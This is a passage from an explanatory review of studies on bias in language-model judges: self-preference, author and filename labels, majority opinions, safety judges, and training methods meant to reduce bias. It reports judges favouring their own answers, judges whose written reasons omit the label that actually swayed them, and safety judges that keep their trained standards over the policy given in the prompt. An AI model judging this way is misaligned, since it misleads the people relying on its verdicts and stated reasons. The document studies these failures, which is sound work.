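The smallest model chose the worse answer about half the time, as expected by chance, whether it or another model had written that answer. The 32B model was much better at rejecting worse answers, but it improved more on other models' answers than on its own. Its illegitimate self-preference, the rate at which it chose its own answer when that answer was worse, was less than half the smallest model's. However, more than half of that remaining rate was in excess of the rate at which it chose other models' worse answers.

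The excess of 11.9 points applies only when the judge's own answer is worse. In *Beyond the Surface*, which supplied the data, the panel preferred Llama's answer to that of Qwen2.5-32B in 39.8 percent of comparisons, so the excess adds about 0.398 × 11.9, or 4.7, undeserved wins per 100 comparisons. Overall, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own answer only 2.6 points more often than the panel did, because it also chose Llama's answer in some comparisons where the panel preferred Qwen's. The two papers count choices slightly differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that a judge with a small overall bias can still have a larger bias towards its own answers when they are worse.

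The AlpacaEval results depend on the panel, which agreed with human graders on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so a judge that prefers its own answer against the panel's view may sometimes be right. On MMLU, which has checked answers, the excess also grew with size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. It rose less evenly on maths and programming, and the maths result for the 72B model is based on only 20 wrong answers. Factors other than size also matter, since Gemma-2-9B had the largest excess on AlpacaEval, at 22.9 points.

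On multiple-choice questions, some of the excess could still arise because the judge rates a particular option as correct. If the right option is A, for example, the judge may have chosen B and the substitute model C. A judge that rates B as correct will favour B over A more than it favours C over A, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the explanation differed. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors of about 2.4. For the other eight judges it was zero or negative.

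A second check used only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall ability. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B was again 7.9 points, but it fell to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B, both too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that larger models favour their own answers more is therefore suggestive but not firm. All the judges in these tests are also old by the standards of December 2026.

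Reasoning before the verdict reduces the raw effect on maths. When Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step, the rate at which it chose its own wrong maths answers over right ones fell from 57 to 19 percent. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 71 to 56 percent. The benefit is less consistent with the control in place. In the tables by Roytburg and colleagues, which cover five judges and three tasks, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 judge-task pairs. But on maths it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. These comparisons are rough because the number of wrong answers differed with and without reasoning.

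### Answers of equal quality

The tests so far use pairs in which one answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead used pairs of about equal quality, where neither choice is a mistake. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of a quarter point. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

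Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models. A choice counted only if the judge picked its own answer in both orders. For a baseline, the same model judged pairs of equal answers that two other models had written, with one of the two designated in advance as the target. The score for self-preference is the difference between two rates:

Self-preference = share of pairs on which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share on which it picks the target in both orders

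A score of zero means the judge treats its own answers like anyone else's. The table gives six of the 20 results. Its last column shows how often the judge chose the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Picks the target in both orders | Self-preference | Accuracy on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
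| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Yang and colleagues found that eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. They found no clear relationship between this preference and the quality of a model's answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all wrote good answers, but the first was nearly neutral, the second favoured its own answers and the third disfavoured them. The two DeepSeek results show that a preference can appear from one release to the next in the same line of models.

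In the published figures for the 20 models, judging accuracy on clear cases was also only weakly correlated with self-preference (about 0.17). Of the 13 models with at least 80 percent accuracy, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly disfavoured them and three did neither. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias, but these results show only that strength does not predict it.

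A score near zero can also be meaningless. Either answer in a baseline pair could have been the target, so the baseline rate should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped. For Llama-3.2-3B, that share is only about 1.4 percent. It chose by position almost every time, so any other preference could hardly show. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored a surprisingly low 55 and 51 percent on clear cases. The prompt's demand for a single letter may have prevented them from judging properly.

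The method's main weakness is that it relies on two other models to decide which answers are equal in quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38 points, which is more than the 0.25-point threshold separating equal from unequal answers. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and the method agreed with them on 79.8 percent of pairs, many of which were deliberately difficult. The main conclusions held when the researchers varied the threshold between 0 and 0.75.

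The baseline also doesn't account for how appealing other judges find the judge's own answers, because it measures only how the judge treats other models' answers on average. If most judges found Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers a little too plain, for instance, Claude would have a negative score even if it judged every author's answers by the same standards. To rule this out, other judges would have to compare the same pairs.

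### The same answers before different judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, in random order and without names. The researchers compared the rank that an answer received from its own author with the average rank it received from the other seven judges:

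Answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own author

A positive value means the model placed its own answer closer to first. The average ranks in the table are derived from the published bias and how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
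| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The size of the bias did not follow the quality of the answers. It barely changed when the researchers removed the grading criteria (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions), and it hardly depended on whether the judges could see the names of the models that wrote the answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias averaged only 0.53 to 0.62 places.

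This measure doesn't compare strong and weak models well, because a judge can't rank its own answers higher than first. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could move them up by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol could move its own answers up much further. A model whose answers the other judges always ranked first would have a measured bias of zero, however strongly it favoured them.

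Other measures on the same data disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen if Terra is a strict grader that gives everyone low scores but is less strict with itself. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, uses a measure that corrects for strictness:

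Adjusted self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's scores for others) − (peers' score for the judge − peers' scores for others)

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, had an adjusted self-preference of +0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5's adjusted self-preference was only +0.11.

But neither study can separate favouritism from a difference in standards. A model's training shapes both how it answers a medical question and how it judges answers, so it may rank its own answers highly because they meet the standards it applies to all answers. Independent human verdicts would help show whether those standards are good, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published. *K-Bench* acknowledges the same limit and advises readers to trust the ranking from neutral judges where it differs from the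 pooled one.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measures how much more often a judge prefers answers from its own model or a related one than human labellers do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. It does this because all judges may favour a certain kind of answer more than people do. The result was positive for most of the pairs it tested.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, by contrast, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in data about "AI-AI bias", the tendency of language models to choose text by a model over text by a person. It also describes a study by Chae and colleagues in which self-preference disappeared on three of four grading criteria after corrections for quality and strictness.

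### The limit that accuracy sets

The excess measured by Roytburg and colleagues cannot keep growing as judges approach perfect accuracy. It is the rate at which a judge chooses its own worse answers minus the rate for substitute answers. The second rate can't be negative, so the excess can't exceed the first. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answers 22.3 percent of the time on AlpacaEval, and its excess was 11.9 points. If a later model did so only 5 percent of the time, its excess could be at most 5 points, and a judge that never did so would have none. Better judgement therefore eventually removes self-preference on pairs with a clear winner, although the excess can rise first.

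As with position bias, greater accuracy limits self-preference only when one answer is clearly better. LongCat-Flash-Chat could therefore judge every clear case correctly and still pick its own answer whenever a rival's was equally good. It would not need to recognise its own work to do this, because a slight preference for its own style would be enough to decide every tie.

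## Do labels about the author or other people's opinions change verdicts?

Labels change the verdicts of most judges researchers have tested, including models in use in late 2026. The average effect on the newest judges is usually no more than a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale, but the effect on a particular document can be several times larger. The direction of the effect differs between judges.

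### The label-swap test

Experimenters measure this effect by keeping the text fixed and changing only what the prompt says about it, such as who wrote it, when it was written, or how many people agree with it. Suppose a judge gives a short story 6 out of 10 with the note "written by a person" and 5 with the note "written by a language model". Because the story is the same, its quality cannot explain the difference. In pairwise judging, the experimenter labels each answer, then swaps the labels without moving the answers.

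Differences in quality are harder to rule out as an explanation in self-preference tests without labels. But a verdict that shifts with the label doesn't prove that the judgment was unreasonable, because the judge isn't told that the labels are arbitrary. Outside an experiment, the label "expert" might be useful evidence, like the stronger-model label in the worked example.

### Telling a judge that the work is its own

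Text often carries traces of its author, and recent models can sometimes use them to identify who wrote it, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). To keep such traces out of their experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models select story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

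For the label test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost identically without labels, making 40 pairs per judge. The judge rated each selection separately, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
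|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.43 points, while the true author moved it by about 0.02. False labels had the same effect as true ones.

All ten judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, by between 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.65 points (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). Compared with no label, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another model's" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "another model's" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "another model's".

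A judge can favour work labelled as its own even if it scores its own work lower in a blind test. Without labels, Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than those of other models, but it scored a selection higher when the prompt attributed it to Grok.

Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, so Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not simply make the judges more generous. This matters most in systems where a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt often identifies the author.

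### Names in a filename

A much weaker cue also affects newer judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. He had written the documents himself and never put them online. Only the filename in the prompt changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Chen.md". Each judge scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, so chance has little influence on the averages. The table gives the average change in score from the plain filename, calculated from Popov's published contrasts.

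| Judge | "from Sergey" | "from Chen" | "from ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

All three judges slightly favored work labeled with a human name. Sonnet favored work labeled with a model's name by the same amount, while Argon penalized it.

Some effects on single documents were much larger than these averages. Sonnet scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher under the name "Claude" than under the names of rival models, but it scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under "Claude". The average difference across the four documents was −0.10 points. The largest gap between two filenames on the same document was 0.85 points, almost half the 1.9-point gap between Sonnet's average scores for the best and worst documents.

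In a follow-up with 90 model-written texts, Popov split the variation caused by labels into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The constant part made up about 63 percent of the variation for Sol and Argon but only 18 percent for Sonnet. Subtracting an average bonus or penalty from Sonnet's scores would therefore leave most of its label bias in place.

The effect of a label can also depend on how the document reaches the judge. In the main experiment, the name "Claude" raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer by 0.7 points compared with the plain filename. The increase disappeared when Popov sent the same text through different software. When Sonnet opened the answer as an uploaded file, the name lowered the score by 0.3 points. This was a small exploratory check on one document, but it suggests that a label test should use the same software as the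 system it is meant to assess.

### Dates, experts and education

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested a wider range of labels on six older judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair in the prompt, they added a false description of each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the descriptions and asked the judges again.

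They measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when the second text had it. This is a net figure, so the share of verdicts that changed may be higher. The table gives this figure for two of the labels used on the stories, and shows how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author (points) | Reasons that mention education |
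|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The judges also preferred stories attributed to people over those attributed to language models, by 7 to 45 points. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favoured a "human" answer by 7 points and an "expert" answer by 18 over one of unknown origin. Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect. They shifted verdicts by −6 to +8 points in no consistent direction, which could be due to chance with only 100 pairs.

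Reacting to dates is easier to defend on factual questions than on stories. A recent answer to a factual question may well be more up to date, but the year a story was written is much weaker evidence of its quality. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did react to dates more strongly on factual questions (30 and 37 points) than on stories. Judges may still rely on such labels when quality is a matter of taste because they have less other evidence.

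### Why a judge's reasons are a weak test for bias

Many developers read a judge's explanations to check that it is deciding on the right grounds. In this experiment, that check would have missed most of the bias. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts moved 71 points towards the story labelled "2025", but none of its 200 explanations mentioned the date.

Explanations can also suggest a bias when the verdicts show little sign of one. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons and Gemma 3 did so in 25 percent, but their net shifts were −3 and 0 points. A judge can also mention a label and still be swayed by it. The same two models mentioned the date in 57 and 46 percent of their reasons on these questions, and shifted by 32 and 37 points towards the newer answer.

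The output format may partly explain why the judges' stated reasons left out these cues. The prompt asked for the chosen answer and then for a brief reason. Because a language model writes its output in order, the reason could only justify a choice already made. Reasoning written before the verdict might mention such cues more often, but Marioriyad and colleagues did not test this. With either order, swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts measures the effect without relying on the judge's account of it.

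### Other people's opinions

Experimenters test the effect of a false majority by adding the claim to the prompt, as in the tests of DeepSeek-R1. But some AI systems produce such claims in normal use, because several models discuss a question before one gives the final answer. If the judge reads the discussion, the opinions in it can affect a score by changing the answer or how the judge rates it.

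*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated these two effects. Four small open models answered a question, read the views of six invented people and answered again. The six were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated each revised answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once with the six opinions hidden and once with them visible. The answer was the same both times, so any difference between the two ratings must come from the judge.

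Other people's opinions changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability that a revised answer supported a particular wrong claim. The estimate averaged 14 percent when the model saw no opinions, 9 percent after six correct opinions and 33 percent after six wrong ones. Calling one of the six people with wrong opinions a "team leader" or something similar raised the figure from 26 to 40 percent.

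The opinions also changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every judge. The researchers' statistical model has a coefficient for each judge that is positive if correct opinions raise its ratings and wrong opinions lower them. For Mistral 7B it was 0.637. Because the model works in log-odds, this means that seeing six correct opinions multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by

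e^0.637 ≈ 1.9

Correct opinions lowered the odds by 9% to 28% for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen2.5 7B hardly reacted on this benchmark, but it did react on two others.

The statistical model does not include whether the answer agreed with the six opinions, so its results do not show that Mistral follows the majority or that the other judges resist it. A judge that sided with a wrong majority would rate an answer higher if it repeated the wrong claim and lower if it rejected it, so the coefficient could be positive or negative. Correct opinions could also help a judge notice a mistake, which would be a legitimate reason to lower a score. Guerra and colleagues do establish that ratings from a judge that read the discussion are not comparable with ratings from one that did not.

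### The author's nationality

The clearest demographic effect comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models from early 2025 wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 percent. It rated each statement once with no author named and nine times with different attributions, including "a person from China", "a person from France" and the names of the models themselves, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

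The models agreed with nearly every statement when no author was named, usually at 90 percent or more. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed a statement to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

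DeepSeek's agreement with one statement, that Taiwan is a sovereign state, was 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". In its reasoning, DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This reasoning revealed the cue, unlike most of the explanations that Marioriyad and colleagues collected.

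The direction of the effect also depended on the topic. DeepSeek agreed slightly more, by 1.2 points, with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. The ratings measure agreement rather than quality, so they cannot show how much an author's nationality would change the grade for an essay on a subject like photosynthesis.

### Ignoring context that matters

A judge that ignores labels may still be a poor one. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 machine-learning conference submissions with the authors' institutions hidden, replaced with prestigious ones, or replaced with obscure invented ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other model's were just as stable.

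But the quality of the papers hardly affected the scores either. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Both models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read the text without figures. They found only 12 percent of the 145 errors that Alharbi had planted, and 22 percent when told to check the paper's claims against its results and figures.

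Safety judges, which classify requests to a chatbot as harmful or not, can ignore even explicit instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety classification. They added two kinds of relevant context: explanations of unfamiliar terms and changes to the definition of "unsafe".

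The explanations helped when the terms were likely to be unfamiliar to the judges. On 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, they raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harmful requests and false alarms, by 0.06. On requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, and the judges kept more than 70 percent of their verdicts. Keeping a verdict may be appropriate, because an explanation does not change whether a request is harmful, and a judge that already interprets the term correctly has no reason to change its verdict.

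The changed definitions are a stricter test because they do change the correct verdict. One version classified all sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but on average they changed only 5 percent. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the original policy, which suggests that they had mostly been applying standards learned in training.

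The judges could follow the new rules better than these results suggest. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and kept the same criteria, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. They seem to have difficulty when a new rule conflicts with what they have learned to label unsafe. A company that writes its own safety policy into the prompt may therefore get verdicts based on the model developer's policy.

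### Does accuracy predict any of this?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether more accurate judges are less biased by labels. Ratings of story ingredients, writing quality and political statements have no correct answers to compare them with, and Marioriyad and colleagues do not report whether their judges chose the better text. Guerra and colleagues tested their judges on answers known to be right or wrong, but published only the average across judges. Without a reference answer, the four open judges rated only 73 percent of the correct answers 4 or 5.

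Of these studies, only Alloula and colleagues report testing the relationship. They found no consistent correlation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it responded to added context or to a new definition. This shows that agreement with human verdicts is a poor guide to whether a safety judge will follow a new policy. It doesn't show whether accurate judges are better at ignoring labels, because the test used context that a judge should take into account.

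*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) reports accuracy and bias for nine models but does not test whether the two are related. The models classified claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" as fair or unfair. The researchers varied who made the claim, for instance by adding "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person", and kept the justification the same.

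Grok 4 Fast was the most accurate model, at 76 percent, and called claims by non-binary people fair 24 percentage points more often than claims by men and women. GPT-4o mini, at 69 percent accuracy, favoured non-binary people by 10 points over men and 5 over women. The least accurate model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed no significant difference. But it was right only 53 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50, so its verdicts barely depended on whether the claim was fair or who made it.

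## What happens to bias when a judge is trained to be accurate?

Training a judge to give correct verdicts can make it less sensitive to the order of two answers, but does not remove this position bias. There is less evidence on other cues. In the closest controlled test, training a model with a reward for correct answers alone left it about as easily swayed by a false majority as before. Adding a penalty for following the majority made it much more robust.

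### How developers train judges

The common training methods all start from examples with a known correct verdict, such as two answers to a maths problem where only one is right. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use such examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher model writes an explanation and a verdict for each example, and the developers train the judge to reproduce the outputs with correct verdicts. Preference optimisation also uses the teacher's incorrect outputs. The developers pair a correct and an incorrect output for the same example and train the judge to make the correct one more probable relative to the other, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

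In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict without a teacher, and it earns a reward when the verdict is correct. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are correct and each correct one earns 1 point, the average is 0.75. Training then makes the six correct outputs more likely, because they scored above average, and the two wrong ones less likely.

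Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained judges resisted common biases better than models that were only prompted. But none of the three methods targets bias directly. If the label records only which answer is better, training discourages a bias only where the bias produces wrong verdicts.

### What a reward for accuracy leaves alone

When a judge cannot tell which of two answers is right, rewarding accuracy does not favor consistent choices over always picking the first answer. Suppose training shows the judge the pair in both orders and gives 1 point for each correct choice. If the judge always picks the first answer, it is right in exactly one order and scores 1 point. If it instead chooses one answer at random and picks it in both orders, it scores either 2 points or 0, which also averages 1 point.

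Rewarding the judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders discourages position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer earns nothing, while one that guesses but picks the same answer in both orders earns the point half the time. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *J1*.

The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, without human labels. For 17,000 user requests, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that version, and its answer counted as the worse of the pair. The other 5,000 pairs came from maths problems with known solutions. Each pair appeared in both orders in the same training batch, so position did not predict the right verdict.

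A consistency reward can lower the flip rate without making the judge better at evaluating content. If a judge stops flipping on 8 percent of pairs and guesses consistently instead, it will be right in both orders on about half of those pairs and wrong in both orders on the other half, so its average accuracy stays the same.

The table shows results for three of the trained judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The multitask model learned both to compare pairs of answers and to score single answers.

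| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9% and 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 74.6% and 74.2% | 65.2% | 14.5% |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | 76.8% and 76.2% | 67.0% | 17.0% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the two orders, so these judges have almost no overall preference for either position. They still change between a seventh and a fifth of their verdicts when the order is reversed. Some of this is chance, since combining several sampled verdicts raised the share of pairs the judges got right in both orders. The rest could come from position preferences that vary between pairs and average out.

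The multitask model is the most accurate of the three judges, about 2 points ahead of J1-Qwen-32B, but it changes its verdict more often than J1-Qwen-32B when the order of the responses is swapped. Its accuracy advantage comes from pairs that J1-Qwen-32B gets wrong in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges on the same pairs, rewarding them for giving the better answer the higher score. Order cannot affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, but the judge can give both answers the same score, which happened on 10.5 to 13.7 percent of pairs. The pointwise judges still ranked 65.0 to 70.6 percent of pairs correctly, more than the pairwise judges got right in both orders. Scoring answers separately removes position bias by changing the task, but it does not address bias from cues inside an answer, such as length or tone.

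### When order consistency is only measured

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge pairs of answers, using JudgeLM's training set of 100,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. It gains 2 points if its scores rank the answers as the label does and loses 1.5 if they do not, with smaller bonuses for scores close to GPT-4's and for a wide enough gap between the two scores. The prompt included an instruction to avoid bias from order, length and style, but the reward included no term for these biases.

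Agreement with the GPT-4 labels rose from 76.9 to 83.7 percent. The judge's consistency when the answers were swapped, which the researchers measured but did not reward, rose from 77.1 to 84.5 percent. Accuracy training therefore reduced the number of verdicts that changed after a swap by about a third, but the test did not include repeated prompts, so some of the reduction may come from a drop in random variation.

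The improvement was one-sided:

| Judge | Consistent after a swap | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 77.1% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 84.5% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| JudgeLM, a supervised judge | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |

Training removed more than half of the cases in which the judge favoured the first answer but none in which it favoured the second. Its overall preference therefore shifted from the first answer to the second and grew from 3.0 to 4.7 points. Chen and colleagues describe the trained judge as more balanced, which is true compared with JudgeLM but not with the model they started from.

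JudgeLM was less consistent than the untrained Qwen model even though its developers had trained it for judging, so training on correct verdicts does not guarantee a low flip rate. The comparison cannot show that supervised fine-tuning caused the inconsistency, because JudgeLM was built on a different model.

### Training with a majority that is right half the time

A majority claim that is right half the time gives no clue to the answer, just as position gives none when both orders are shown. Wang and colleagues based Epistemic Independence Training, the method in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, on this idea.

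The researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro dataset and kept one right and one wrong option for each. They trained on 4,637 questions in maths, physics, law and chemistry and tested on 432 in biology, computer science, economics and health. Each training prompt included a made-up claim after the options, such as "90% of people believe option X is better", with varying wording and percentages. The claim supported the right option in half the prompts and the wrong one in the other half.

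The reward has three parts. The model earns 0.1 for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format and 1 for a correct answer. An independence term then depends on the claim. If the majority is wrong, the model gains 0.5 for answering correctly and loses 0.5 for following it. If the majority is right, a correct answer earns nothing extra and a wrong one costs 0.3. The totals, assuming the required format, are:

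| Claimed majority | Model's answer | Accuracy term alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.4 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −0.2 |

With the accuracy term alone, a model receives an average reward of 0.5 whether it always follows the majority, always opposes it or guesses at random. With the full reward, following gets 0.35, guessing 0.525 and opposing 0.70, while a model that is always right gets 1.35.

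Wang and colleagues write that the best policy under this reward must ignore the claim entirely. This does not quite follow, because the values they chose slightly favour opposing the majority. To maximise its expected reward, a model that is unsure of the answer would choose the majority's option only if that option were at least 61 percent likely to be right. Rewarding independence equally in both situations would remove this imbalance.

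In practice, training made Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, more robust to false majority claims without making it contrarian. The share of answers that stayed the same after a false claim rose from 63.6 to 80.0 percent. When the claim was true, the share hardly changed (90.4 percent before training and 89.7 after). Accuracy without any claim rose from 77.0 to 84.4 percent. In three more runs with different random seeds, the share of answers that stayed the same after a false claim was 77.9 to 78.7 percent, slightly lower than in the first run but still far above the untrained model.

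### Which part of the training matters

Two sets of ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the method, help explain the improvement. The first changed the training data. When every majority claim in training was false, robustness to false claims rose further, to 84.2 percent, but robustness to true claims fell from 90.4 to 71.2 percent. The model had learned to reject the majority's claims, so its judgments still depended on the majority.

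The second set changed the reward. Without the independence term, robustness to false claims was 65.8 percent, only 2.2 points above the untrained model. Wang and colleagues describe the results of training with the accuracy term alone as indistinguishable from the untrained model's.

The paper does not specify which data these reward ablations used. If it was the balanced set, then balancing the cue was not enough to make the model ignore it. The calculation above suggests why. On questions the model cannot answer, following a majority that is right half the time does not lower the expected accuracy reward, so a model that already follows the majority can keep doing so unless the independence term penalizes it.

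This is only part of the explanation, because a reward for accuracy alone should still discourage the model from following a false majority on questions it can answer. Many of the untrained model's failures were of this kind. In one example, it correctly recalled that the decay of polonium-210 releases about 5.4 million electronvolts, then chose 4.7 because the prompt included a claim that "authoritative research" favoured that option. An accuracy reward would penalise that answer. Perhaps 200 training steps were too few for the penalty to have much effect, or perhaps the model rarely produced the better answer during training. The published results do not show whether either explanation is correct.

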